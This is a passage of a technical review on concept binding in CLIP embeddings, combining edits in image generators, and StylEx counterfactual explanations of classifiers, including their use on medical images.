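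The theorem also makes strong assumptions: concepts have two values, the readout is linear, and the requirements hold for every permitted training set. It assumes the encoder stays fixed while the training set varies, but in practice developers train an encoder once, on one dataset. The theorem also does not carry over to nonlinear image generators such as StyleGAN, where age and glasses remained entangled even though their boundaries were nearly orthogonal.

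### Binding

The theorem describes each image by a single list of concepts. A picture with two objects needs more than that, because the model has to represent which attribute belongs to which object. If every concept contributes one fixed vector, then

u_red + u_cube + u_blue + u_sphere = u_blue + u_cube + u_red + u_sphere

If a scene's embedding is the sum of one vector for each color and shape in it, a red cube and a blue sphere get the same embedding as a blue cube and a red sphere, because the order of addition doesn't matter. This is true for any choice of vectors, including orthogonal ones.

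CLIP often behaves as if it used such a sum. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022) describes a test with rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. For pictures of one object, CLIP chose the right label out of five 92.39% of the time on the main test set. For pictures of two objects, accuracy fell to 31.40%. The wrong labels for these pictures included both ways of mismatching the colours and shapes, so a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere came with the labels "red sphere" and "yellow cube". A model that detected the colours and shapes but not their pairings could usually reject the other two wrong labels and pick at random among the remaining three, so it would be right about a third of the time. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 86.91% on the training combinations, but accuracy on new combinations fell to 0.25%, apparently because the model had memorised the ones it was trained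 on.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a larger test from photographs, called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order). In 28,748 cases, a model has to choose between a caption such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and a version with the adjectives swapped. CLIP was right in 62% of cases, against 50% for guessing, while BLIP, another image-text model, reached 88%. In another 23,937 cases, the wrong caption reverses a relation, as in "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP averaged 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. The word-order tests offer the original caption and four scrambled ones, so guessing gives 20%. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) later reported, in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, that CLIP scored 60% and 48% on the two sets of captions. CLIP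 therefore picks the normal word order more often than guessing would, but it still often picks a scrambled caption.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace this to the training task. When they shuffled the words of every caption in a standard search benchmark, most models found the right images nearly as often as before. Contrastive training is the same kind of task, and a batch seldom contains both a caption and its swapped version, so a model can get a low loss by checking which things are present. Their remedy, NegCLIP, adds swapped captions and very similar images to each batch.

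However, a reader can reject some of ARO's wrong captions, such as "the grass is eating the horse", without seeing the picture. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *SugarCrepe* that models with no access to the image outperformed the best vision-language models on the existing benchmarks of this kind. They used language models to write fluent, sensible wrong captions, then filtered them to reduce the remaining bias. On the resulting benchmark, also called SugarCrepe, the gains from earlier remedies were much smaller than reported. In Koishigarina and colleagues' figures, NegCLIP beats CLIP by 31 and 38 percentage points on ARO's word-order tests, but by only 13 on SugarCrepe's swapped captions (75% against 62%). This weakens the evidence that NegCLIP learned to bind, but not the evidence against CLIP, which did badly even where the wording gave the answer away.

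### Is the geometry at fault?

*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that no amount of training could fix the problem. It lists four things an ideal CLIP-like space should represent: basic image content, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation. The abstract claims that no such space can represent any two of these correctly at once, but the paper argues only that it can't represent basic image content correctly together with any one of the other three.

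For binding, they first argue that an image of two objects is best placed midway between the embeddings of the single objects, where it is most similar to both and least similar to everything else. They then treat an attribute as a small step towards its text embedding, so "red" moves a car and a ball by the same vector. When the parts are added up, a black car with a red ball gets the same embedding as a red car with a black ball. For negation, they derive that "not x" must be the exact opposite of "x". This places "not an apple" closer to "a pear" than to "not a pear", although the two negations have more in common.

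The binding argument depends on the midpoint being the only acceptable position, but the first requirement is only that an image be more similar to what it contains than to what it doesn't. Suppose a car, a ball and a tree have the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The two scenes could lie at (0.70, 0.70, 0.14) and (0.70, 0.70, −0.14). Each scene is much more similar to the car and the ball than to the tree, and the cosine between the two scenes is 0.96, so they are distinct.

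Kang and colleagues' repair replaces the single vector with a grid of cosines. CLIP's encoders also produce a vector for each word or word fragment and for each patch of the image, and the grid contains the cosine for every pairing of the two. The researchers replace the rows for words such as "left of" with fixed random numbers and train a small network to score the grid. Accuracy rose from 30.5% to 63.7% on WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations, and from 20.2% to 39.9% on a test of binding in CLEVR scenes. Guessing gives 25% on both. On ARO's attribution test, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 68.1%, still below NegCLIP's 72.4%. The grid is better at matching captions to pictures, but it can't replace the embedding for editing, because there is no longer one vector to move.

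Koishigarina and colleagues found that the missing information is in CLIP's embeddings. They trained linear probes to answer questions such as "what colour is the cube?" from the embedding of a two-object scene, and tested them on pairings of colour and shape that the probes had not seen. On CLEVR, the probes were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for text, where chance is 12%. But when CLIP itself chose between correct and swapped captions for the same images, it was right only 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. As a control, they trained encoders to represent which attributes were present without assigning them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text, so 12% is too low a baseline, especially for text. With many objects, probe accuracy on CLIP's own image embeddings fell to around 60%.

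Images and text both record the binding, then, but in different directions. The weights of the colour probes for images and for text had a cosine similarity of only 0.20 on CLEVR. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a single matrix A to transform the text embeddings, leaving both encoders untouched, and scored pairs by

f_image · (A f_text)

This raised the similarity of the probes to 0.75, and accuracy at choosing between correct and swapped captions from 58% to 95% on the test images. The gain was smaller on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, where accuracy rose from 62% to 74%, and to only 68% when the training captions came from a less similar source. For attribute binding, this result is evidence against Kang and colleagues' earlier claim that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings would not repair them.

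Differences between text embeddings are also of limited use as directions when a scene has two objects. Subtracting the embedding of "a red cube and a blue sphere" from that of "a blue cube and a red sphere" gives a vector for how the text encoder represents the swap, and image embeddings largely don't represent it the same way.

### Objects as the unit

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026), Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh explain how CLIP stores the binding. The embedding of a scene is roughly a sum of object vectors, such as one for "red cube" and one for "blue sphere", and each object vector has a component besides its colour and shape parts. When they subtracted the colour and shape parts from image embeddings, the accuracy of new probes fell from 94% to 5% for the separate concepts, but only from 96% to 85% for the objects. Subtracting the object vectors removed both the concept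 and the object information.

A researcher can therefore edit the embedding by exchanging whole objects:

z′ = f(x) − u(red cube) + u(blue cube)

After such edits on CLEVR, probes identified the intended objects with 98% accuracy, and a search for the intended scene succeeded almost every time. The researchers had estimated these object vectors by averaging over scenes with two objects. With vectors from pictures of single objects, probe accuracy was 86% and the search succeeded 97% of the time. An edit that only adds "blue" cannot specify that the cube should change rather than the sphere.

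CLIP's object vectors do not follow a simple rule. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its colours and shapes. For objects absent from the training data, the predicted image embeddings usually contained the right colours and shapes, but they matched the right objects in at most 20% of cases. Inserting a blue cube therefore seems to require pictures of blue cubes, which is a problem if the edit is meant to create a combination that is hard to find.

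This is a limitation of CLIP, not of single vectors in general. Uselis and colleagues trained smaller encoders from scratch on synthetic scene descriptions. With enough variety in the training data, the encoders learned to bind concepts into combinations they had never seen. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects in the training data went from 30% to 40%. Adding products of concept vectors to their ordinary sum described the successful models well. Let red be (1, 2), blue (3, 1), cube (1, 0) and sphere (0, 1), and multiply coordinate by coordinate. A red cube and a blue sphere give (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), while a blue cube and a red sphere give (3, 0) + (0, 2) = (3, 2), so the products distinguish the two scenes. The same formula failed on CLIP, where it recovered the concepts but almost none of the objects.

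### Two edits in one picture

All these edits stop at the embedding. Testing whether two edits combine in an image takes four pictures: the original G(s), one with each edit, G(s + a) and G(s + b), and one with both, G(s + a + b). Independent classifiers or human judges then score each picture for the two intended properties and for everything else that matters, such as identity and background. For any score m, the quantity

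I = m(s + a + b) − m(s + a) − m(s + b) + m(s)

is zero if the two effects simply add up. If glasses alone raise the glasses score by 2, a smile alone leaves it unchanged, and both together raise it by only 1, then I = −1, so the smile has weakened the glasses edit.

The effects of two edits can add up exactly and still include changes that neither edit was meant to make. If the effects that Shen and Zhou measured for InterFaceGAN's glasses and age directions added up exactly, applying both edits would raise the glasses score by 0.32, age by 0.69 and gender by 0.72. All three scores would have I = 0, but the largest change would be in gender, which neither edit was meant to affect. The test must therefore check the combined image for spillover as well as checking I.

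The effects of two edits may also not add up, even when each edit is clean on its own, because StyleGAN2 rescales the weights in each layer. In a layer with two channels of equal weight and style values (1, 1), rescaling to length 1 gives (0.71, 0.71). Tripling the first value gives (0.95, 0.32), and tripling the second gives (0.32, 0.95). Tripling both gives (0.71, 0.71) again, so the two edits cancel. The effect is much weaker in real layers, which have far more channels, but two strong edits in the same layer could still interfere.

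Applying the edits in both orders is a useful test only for some methods. With fixed directions, s + a + b and s + b + a are the same code, so the pictures must be identical. The order can matter when the second step depends on the result of the first, as it does with StyleCLIP's mapper, or when a method inverts the edited picture again before the next edit. It also matters for CLIP embeddings if they are rescaled to unit length after each edit. For example, starting at (1, 0, 0), adding (0, 1, 0) and then (0, 0, 1), with rescaling after each step, gives (0.50, 0.50, 0.71), while the reverse order gives (0.50, 0.71, 0.50). The later edit ends up stronger, and the two results are 17° apart. Adding both vectors before rescaling avoids this.

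Trager and colleagues tested addition in a diffusion model by summing ideal words for colours and objects and conditioning Stable Diffusion on the sums. They used the text encoder's output before its final projection, so the vectors were not points in CLIP's shared space. In the ordinary prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" influences the meaning of "green". Given u₀ + u_green + u_house instead, the model drew houses that were green in colour, because averaging over several objects had removed the phrase's special meaning. Other colours also worked, for both houses and bikes. Trager and colleagues say they did not select the images, but they offer them only as qualitative evidence and do not count successes or measure spillover. Each image also shows one main object, so the images do not test binding. Binding is harder for a decoder, since unCLIP sometimes swapped the colours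 of two objects even when it was only reconstructing a picture. Concept Sliders can be combined by adding their weight changes, but the denoising network is nonlinear, so this does not guarantee separate effects in the image either.

If a pair of edits passes the combination test on many starting pictures, at the strengths used in the experiment, a researcher can control the two attributes separately, for example adding glasses without changing apparent age, and vice versa. This does not show that a classifier uses either attribute. A classifier that uses only the shape of the jaw will give the same score to all four pictures (the original, each edit alone, and both together), however well the edits combine. Another classifier might respond only when glasses and grey hair appear together, and clean edits would help to reveal that interaction in the classifier.

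## StylEx: edits built to explain a classifier

A researcher can explain a classifier by searching for edits that change its output, without first identifying which properties the generator controls. The earliest methods of this kind found a single path for each classifier, and many properties changed together along it.

### One direction for one score

Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, wanted to see what makes a picture memorable. They combined BigGAN, which generates a picture from a code z and a class label y such as "cheeseburger", with MemNet, a network that predicts how well people will remember an image. They then trained one direction θ to minimise

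E[(A(G(z + αθ, y)) − (A(G(z, y)) + α))²]

where A is MemNet's score. If a picture scores 0.60 and α is 0.1, the edited picture should score 0.70. Any change that raises the score will do, so θ combines everything that MemNet rewards. As α increased, objects became larger, rounder, brighter and more central, colours became stronger, and backgrounds became plainer.

In a memory game, people also recognised pictures more often after edits that raised the pictures' predicted memorability. But size, brightness and the other factors rose together, so their effects could not be separated. Goetschalckx and colleagues therefore trained a second direction using a measure of object size instead of MemNet, and chose edit strengths that seemed to enlarge the objects by about as much as before. Going by the reported slopes, the log-odds of recognising a picture rose by about 0.18 between the weakest and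 strongest size edits, and by 0.77 for the memorability edits. Size seems to explain roughly a quarter of the effect, if both sets of edits enlarged objects equally and the size edits changed nothing else that affects memory.

GANalyze could only edit pictures that its generator had made. Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration can edit existing images, using a new generator trained for each classifier. According to *DISSECT* (2021), this generator receives an image and a desired change in the classifier's output, and training penalises the difference between the desired and the achieved output. The generator produces a series of pictures that gradually change from one class to the other. However, the method finds only one such path. If the path from "young" to "old" adds glasses, wrinkles and white hair together, we cannot tell from the series which of them the classifier responded to.

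### Training the generator with the classifier

StylEx uses StyleSpace coordinates to change one attribute at a time. A standard StyleGAN2 may not have a coordinate for every feature a classifier uses, because it is trained without the classifier. *Explaining in Style* therefore includes the classifier in the generator's training.

An encoder E turns a photograph x into a vector w. StylEx appends the classifier's output C(x) to w, and learned linear transformations turn the combined vector into style values. From these, the generator produces a reconstruction x′ = G(E(x), C(x)), which a discriminator compares with real images. The encoder, generator and discriminator train together on the sum of four losses:

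Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

- L_adv is the adversarial loss, which is low when the discriminator takes the reconstruction for a real image.
- L_reg is StyleGAN2's penalty for uneven steps in latent space.
- L_rec is the reconstruction loss, ‖x′ − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x, x′) + ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁. Its terms compare the two images pixel by pixel, then in the features of a separate vision network, and finally by the codes that the encoder gives them.
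- L_cls is the classifier loss, D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)], which compares the classifier's outputs for the reconstruction and the photograph.

The last of these is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p′ log(p′/p) over the classes, where p is the classifier's probability for a class given the photograph and p′ is its probability given the reconstruction. Suppose a leaf classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of "sick" and 10% of "healthy". The loss is 0 if the reconstruction gets the same probabilities, 0.51 if it gets 50% for each, and 1.76 if the probabilities are reversed.

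The other losses are not enough to preserve small signs of disease. If the only sign on a leaf is a spot of 8 × 8 pixels in a 256 × 256 picture, it covers about 0.1% of the image. Replacing it with healthy leaf barely increases the pixel loss, and the discriminator can still classify the result as real, because healthy leaves also occur in the training data. But the replacement changes the classifier's output, which raises the KL term, so training pushes the generator to restore the spot. Without any classifier information in training, the generated retinal images all came out as "healthy".

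This loss only requires the classifier's output to match, and a generator might achieve that without drawing the subtle details that matter to the classifier. Lang and Mosseri therefore overstate its effect when they write that it "guarantees" the generated image will include those details.

Training StylEx takes a lot of computation and has to be repeated for each new domain. Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, report that the original team told them training took about a week on eight graphics processors.

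### How AttFind chooses coordinates

After training, AttFind searches for style coordinates that raise the classifier's score for a class y. It begins with a set of images that the classifier assigns to other classes, and measures the score as a logit (the number that the softmax converts into a probability). The search repeats these steps:

1. For each image, raise each unused coordinate by a fixed amount, then lower it instead, and record how much each change alters the logit of y.
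2. Average the changes over the images, separately for each coordinate and direction.
3. Discard any coordinate that increases the average logit in both directions.
4. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
5. Remove the images on which this edit raised the logit by more than a threshold t, since the coordinate already explains them.

The search ends when it has enough coordinates or no images remain. For a small example, suppose that three pictures of cats have to become more like "dog", and that t = 2. The changes in the "dog" logit are as follows:

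| Coordinate and direction | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, up | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1, down | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 2, up | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 2, down | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| 3, up | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 3, down | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Coordinate 3 has the largest mean, but AttFind discards it because the logit rises whether the coordinate is increased or decreased. Perhaps any large change to it makes the picture look less like a cat. AttFind therefore selects increasing coordinate 1 and removes image 1, whose logit rose by 3.0. Over the two remaining images, increasing coordinate 2 raises the logit by a mean of (2.4 + 0.9) / 2 = 1.65. Coordinate 3 still has positive means in both directions, so AttFind selects coordinate 2 and removes image 2. No usable coordinate is left for image 3.

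The search removes explained images so that it selects coordinates that work on the remaining ones. Without this step, it might select several coordinates that all affect the same easy images.

*Explaining in Style* notes that the average change may be viewed as an estimate of an average causal effect. This is reasonable for a coordinate, because AttFind sets its value and leaves the others unchanged, but the estimate may not hold for the feature people use to label that coordinate.

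### Explaining a single picture

A coordinate with a large average effect may barely change the classifier's output for a particular image, so StylEx has two ways of choosing attributes for a single image. Independent selection tries each attribute separately, ranks them by their effect on the classifier's output for that image, and shows the top few. Subset selection finds a set of attributes that together change the decision. It applies the most influential attribute, then repeatedly adds the one that most increases the combined effect, until the predicted class flips.

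For example, suppose image 3's "dog" logit has to rise by 1.5 for the classifier to answer "dog". Coordinate 1 raises it by 1.0 and coordinate 2 by 0.9, so neither is enough alone. If their effects add up, together they raise it by 1.9, and Subset selection finds the flip. In a published example, three changes to a leaf each had a small effect on the classifier, but together they changed its answer from "sick" to "healthy".

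Subset selection searches step by step instead of testing every combination of attributes. With ten attributes, it makes at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 trials, while testing every combination would take 1,023. However, it can miss a pair of attributes that have no effect separately. If a classifier responds only to glasses and grey hair together, changing either one alone in the first round will not affect its output.

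### The attributes StylEx found

*Explaining in Style* applied StylEx to classifiers of faces, animals, leaves, retinal images and bird species. Its supplementary page lists an open mouth, dropped or pointed ears, and the size and shape of the eyes as attributes for cats and dogs. The list for perceived gender begins with stubble, a moustache and lipstick. For the Brewer's blackbird, one of 200 bird species, the top attributes were a black belly, black upperparts and a solid wing pattern.

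The paper describes glasses as the top coordinate for perceived age, but the supplementary page ranks skin pigmentation first, eyebrow thickness second and glasses third. Van de Geijn and colleagues got the same order as the supplementary page when they ran AttFind on 250 faces with the released model.

Researchers chose these names after looking at the edits, since AttFind returns only coordinates and directions. Readers can also draw conclusions about real animals from the names. Lang and Mosseri suggest that a user might infer from the edits that "dogs are more likely to have their mouth open than cats", but the edits show only how changing the image affects the classifier's "dog" score.

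### How often the edits flip a decision

To measure the effect on decisions, *Explaining in Style* changed up to ten coordinates for each of 1,000 randomly chosen images per classifier and counted how many images switched class. The table compares the full StylEx with two versions that use a standard StyleGAN2, one that selects coordinates with AttFind and one that selects them with Wu and colleagues' method.

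| Classifier | Full StylEx | AttFind, standard training | Wu and colleagues' selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats/dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

For faces, nearly all the improvement comes from AttFind. Training with the classifier adds less than one percentage point, which could be chance in a sample of 1,000. The training helps a great deal for wild cats, leaves and retinal images, plausibly because their classes differ in finer details that a standard generator is less likely to reproduce.

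Wu and colleagues' method picks the coordinates whose values differ most between the classes. For perceived age, changing those coordinates flipped 16.9% of the classifier's decisions, while changing the ones AttFind picked from a standard StyleGAN2 flipped 93.0%. There can therefore be a large practical difference between a feature that correlates with a label and one that a classifier uses, a distinction made earlier for directions in CLIP. The comparison favours AttFind because it selects coordinates for their effect on the classifier, whereas Wu and colleagues designed their method to find controls for labelled attributes.

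A flip rate also depends on how many coordinates may change and how far each one moves. Changing ten coordinates flipped the classifier's decision on only a quarter of the cat and dog pictures, and reaching 94% took 40. With 40 changes, the explanation begins to resemble those from GANalyze, because so much of the animal has changed that a viewer can no longer tell which part mattered to the classifier.

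### What people saw in the edits

*Explaining in Style* also tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants watched two animations of the same coordinate changing in different images. They then chose which of two further animations showed the same kind of change, so guessing would give 50%. Accuracy for StylEx's top six coordinates, with accuracy for Wu and colleagues' coordinates in parentheses, was 96.0% (78.3%) for perceived gender, 98.3% (85.0%) for perceived age, 91.6% (91.0%) for leaves and 93.3% (65.0%) for cats and dogs.

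In the leaf results, people recognised the two sets of coordinates about equally well, but one set flipped 91.2% of the classifier's decisions and the other only 14.6%. This test therefore depends little on the classifier, since a coordinate can produce a clear and consistent visible change that hardly affects the classifier's decisions.

A second group of participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For every StylEx coordinate except one, all the descriptions shared a word. Participants who used the same word did not always report the same change. For one coordinate, all six participants whose answers appear on the supplementary page mentioned glasses, but some wrote that the glasses became bigger and others that they became smaller or narrower. They may have disagreed because the animation alternates between the original and the edited picture.

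Asking participants for the most prominent change also misses less noticeable ones. Suppose a coordinate opens a dog's mouth and slightly sharpens its fur. Participants would write "mouth", even if the classifier responded only to the fur. The study is good evidence that a coordinate produces a visible change people can name. To show that this change moved the score, a researcher would have to vary it separately from everything else the coordinate alters, as Goetschalckx and colleagues tried to do for object size.

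### Two replications

Two teams presented replications of StylEx at NeurIPS 2022, a machine-learning conference, under the same title. Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt StylEx from scratch because the training code was missing. They trained it on three datasets and ran a study with 54 users. They conclude that the attributes were distinct, able to flip the classifier's decisions and identifiable by people "to a certain degree". But their images had much lower resolution and poorer quality than the originals, so they do not consider the results directly comparable.

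"Explaining in Style" also reports that FID got worse as explanations changed more attributes. This is a problem for images that need many edits before the classifier's prediction flips, because the loss of realism may be partly responsible for the change.

Van de Geijn and colleagues relied mainly on the only model the original team had released, a model for perceived age. In their recognition test, 30 users scored 94.0% for perceived gender and 97.8% for perceived age, close to the original figures. The age animations came from the original supplementary material, so the age result confirms that other people see the same changes but does not test whether newly trained models produce them.

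The results of the description study were less uniform. For most face coordinates, at least 70% of users chose the same word, such as "eyebrow" or "mustache". For a coordinate that altered skin colour, the most common word was "bright", which 37% used, followed by "skin" and "light". This is probably the same coordinate that ranked first for perceived age under the name "skin pigmentation". If people cannot tell whether it changes the skin or the lighting, the edit does not support a claim that the classifier relies on pigmentation.

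The team ran out of time to test the benefit of training with the classifier. Their own training runs on small images of handwritten digits sometimes failed to converge. In one run that did converge, the classifier labeled every image "8", which amounted to training without a classifier. For one face, the released classifier gave a probability of 39%, while the original paper reports 17%.

### Sufficient edits and necessary features

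A flip shows that an edit was sufficient to change the decision on that picture. It does not show that the original decision depended on the edited feature being present. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, define a probability for each case:

SUF = P(y_{A←a} | â, ŷ)

NEC = P(ŷ_{A←â} | a, y)

Here a means that attribute A is present and â that it is absent, while y is the output of interest and ŷ is the other output. The subscript A←a means setting the attribute to "present". SUF is the share of pictures with neither the attribute nor the output y whose output changes to y when the attribute is added. NEC is the share of pictures with both the attribute and the output y whose output changes to ŷ when the attribute is removed.

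SUF and NEC can differ widely. Imagine a classifier that labels a face "old" if it has glasses or white hair. Every "young" face lacks both, so adding glasses always changes the label, and SUF = 1. If 80% of the "old" faces with glasses also have white hair, removing the glasses changes the label for only the other 20%, so NEC = 0.2.

A classifier might answer "old" only if a face has both glasses and white hair. Removing glasses from an "old" face then always flips the answer, so NEC = 1. If 10% of the "young" faces without glasses have white hair, adding glasses flips only those, so SUF = 0.1. A researcher who only added glasses would conclude that this classifier hardly uses them.

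AttFind starts with images outside a class and searches for edits that move them towards it, so it is closer to a test of sufficiency than of necessity. Moving the glasses coordinate the other way on faces that already have glasses would test necessity. The published flip rates don't give the probability of sufficiency or necessity for a single feature, because each flip may involve up to ten coordinates. Both probabilities also leave out features that shift the score without changing the decision, although a classifier relies on those too.

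Estimating either probability requires edits that change only the attribute in question. Alipour and colleagues train a small network to move a latent code towards the desired attribute values, and acknowledge that other attributes change too. They see this as an advantage, because attributes that usually occur together change together, which makes the pictures more realistic. But if adding glasses also makes a face look older, the SUF measures the effect of both changes.

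### Could a coordinate carry a hidden signal?

Training the generator with the classifier could also explain the flips. The KL term rewards any picture that gets the right output from the classifier, so the generator might learn to add a faint pattern that the classifier responds to but people do not notice. Gal and colleagues' generator learned such patterns when they trained it to raise CLIP's score.

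Such a pattern could share a coordinate with a visible change, like brown spots on a leaf. AttFind would tend to select this coordinate because it searches for the coordinates with the largest effects on the classifier.

Other parts of the training discourage this. The discriminator may detect an unnatural pattern, and the reconstruction loss penalises differences from the photograph, though only slightly if the pattern is faint. The results for faces are also reassuring, because AttFind flipped almost as many faces with a standard StyleGAN2, which cannot adapt to the classifier, as with the full StylEx. For leaves and retinal images, however, the flip rate rose sharply when the classifier was included in training. The rise could come from better drawing of disease signs, from hidden patterns, or from both. The top attributes matched known signs of disease, but a hidden pattern could still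 accompany a visible sign.

StylEx's edits may therefore contain hidden signals, but *Explaining in Style* does not test for them. An independent check would need a classifier that was not used to train the generator.

If the two models were trained separately, training would no longer reward such patterns. Wehrheim et al. train a GAN and a classifier separately, then connect their internal spaces with a linear map, which takes little computation. However, a generator trained separately may leave out details the classifier needs, as the standard StyleGAN2 did with retinal disease.

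## Counterfactual edits of medical images

Some medical classifiers can predict things from an image that doctors can't. For example, a classifier can use a photograph of the retina to predict whether someone smokes. An edit that changes the classifier's output might reveal an unknown sign of disease or a flaw in the data. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2024) used StylEx to look for both. The team, mostly at Google, released the study as a preprint in 2023.

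### Eight tasks and four stages

The study covered eight yes-or-no tasks. The table gives each classifier's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one (guessing gives 50%). The last two columns show how many attributes passed an automatic filter and how many of those an expert panel discussed.

| Images | Task | AUC | Passed | Discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
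| Front of the eye | Cataract | 87.3% | 4 | 2 |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 79.1% | 5 | 2 |
| Front of the eye | High HbA1c (a measure of blood sugar) | 70.2% | 3 | 2 |
| Retina | Sex | 93.9% | 6 | 1 |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 77.8% | 4 | 1 |
| Retina | Smoking | 70.8% | 3 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | Abnormal | 96.9% | 8 | 3 |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | 96.1% | 9 | 3 |

The first stage is to train a classifier and test it on held-out images. Lang and colleagues wanted an AUC of about 80%, because visualising what a classifier has learned about a condition is of little use if it has learned very little. Four of the eight classifiers fell short, two of them by about ten percentage points.

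In the second stage, the researchers froze the classifier and trained StylEx to preserve the classifier's outputs. For most of the classifiers, these outputs included predictions of the patient's sex and whether the patient was over 60. The researchers could therefore check whether an edit that raised the predicted probability of a disease also changed the predicted sex or age.

The third stage searches for style coordinates that affect the classifier. Lang and colleagues discarded the first 2,048 of 5,952 coordinates, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes. They raised and lowered each of the others by four standard deviations on 1,000 images, half from each class, and counted the images on which the predicted probability changed by more than 0.15. A coordinate passed if this happened on more than about 10% of images in both classes, or 20% in one. Raising and lowering it also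 had to push the prediction in opposite directions. They adjusted the 10% threshold by hand for each classifier to keep the number of attributes manageable.

The 0.15 threshold applies to the change in the classifier's output, whether or not the decision flips. With a decision cutoff of 0.5, a rise from 0.30 to 0.46 counts although the decision stays the same, while a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 flips the decision but doesn't count. The threshold is also harder to reach when the classifier is confident. Going from 0.40 to 0.55 takes an increase of 0.6 in the logit, but going from 0.02 to 0.17 takes 2.3, so the search may miss features that matter mainly in clear-cut cases.

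In the fourth stage, a panel interpreted the edits. It included ophthalmologists or a radiologist, along with machine-learning engineers, epidemiologists and an expert in human–computer interaction. For each attribute, the panel saw five animated examples and how the prediction changed in each. The clinicians described what was changing, the social scientists added their notes, and everyone searched the literature before discussing the edits together.

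The panel had time to review only 15 of the 42 attributes that passed the filter. One expert in each field chose them, partly because they were clear and physiologically plausible. This selection probably makes the published findings look more sensible than the full set would, since the experts were less likely to choose hidden patterns or strange shortcuts. Lang and colleagues also found edits that the experts could see but could not explain.

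### Known signs, likely confounders and new leads

In a blog post with the same title as the study, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) sort the findings into known signs, possible confounders and possible new signals.

The known signs serve as positive controls, or tests whose right answer is known in advance. Edits that raised the predicted probability of cataract added cortical spokes, which are cloudy streaks running from the edge of the lens towards its centre. Edits that raised the predicted probability of abnormality in a chest X-ray enlarged the left ventricle of the heart. In retinal photographs, widening the veins raised the predicted probability of smoking, and narrowing the arteries raised the predicted probability of high blood pressure. Cortical spokes help define one type of cataract, whereas wide veins are only associated with smoking. These results are good evidence that StylEx can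 find medically meaningful features. However, the experts knew which condition each classifier predicted, which may have made familiar signs easier to see.

A confounder is a factor related to both the image feature and the condition, so that the two occur together without either causing the other. Exposure is a likely example. Making a chest X-ray lighter or darker changed the predicted probability of "abnormal". Hospitals often X-ray very sick patients in bed with portable machines, and the exposure of these images varies more than that of standard X-rays taken standing up. A classifier could therefore use exposure as a sign that the patient was in a hospital bed. The summary of the published version refers to underexposure, but its results refer to overexposed, darker images, so we can safely conclude only that exposure affects the prediction, not in which direction.

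The researchers could partly check another suspected confounder, the use of bedside X-rays. Edits that moved the collarbones higher lowered the predicted probability that a patient was Black. Collarbones usually appear higher in bedside X-rays, which made up 68.9% of the images of Black patients in this dataset and 75.9% of those of white patients. This difference fits the classifier's behaviour. The panel had expected bedside X-rays to be more common among Black patients, who have higher hospitalisation rates, but that would have produced the opposite effect.

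The difference is small, though. By my calculation from these counts, guessing race from the view alone would give an AUC of about 53%, compared with the classifier's 96.1%. The view therefore can't explain most of the classifier's performance, although it may explain this edit.

The best-known possible new lead is that edits making the eyelid margin paler raised the predicted probability of high HbA1c. The panel suggested that the pallor might reflect meibomian gland disease, which affects the oil glands along the eyelid margin and is more common in people with diabetes. But every patient in this dataset had diabetes, so the classifier was separating poorly controlled from better controlled cases. The panel's explanation therefore requires the gland disease to get worse as blood sugar rises. The HbA1c classifier was also the least accurate of the eight, and the panel listed makeup, medications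 and irritants as other possible causes of the pallor.

Thickening the corneal arcus, a pale ring around the cornea that becomes more common with age, lowered the same classifier's predicted probability of high HbA1c, although HbA1c tends to rise with age. The selection of patients may explain this misleading association. The photographs came from an eye-screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained may have been unusually healthy. Plots of HbA1c and eye disease against age in the dataset supported this explanation.

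These checks used the study's own data. Testing the eyelid idea clinically would require examining the glands of patients with known HbA1c and comparing patients of similar age, sex and makeup use.

Clinicians have tested the more basic question of whether edited images show recognisable disease. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models*, five ophthalmologists judged whether retinal photographs were healthy or showed diabetic retinopathy. They were right 81% of the time on 20 real images and 78% of the time on 20 counterfactual ones. With so few images, the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.41 to 1.65, so the edited images could still be considerably harder to judge. Even a perfect result would confirm only that the edits contain signs doctors already know.

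### Eyeliner and haemoglobin

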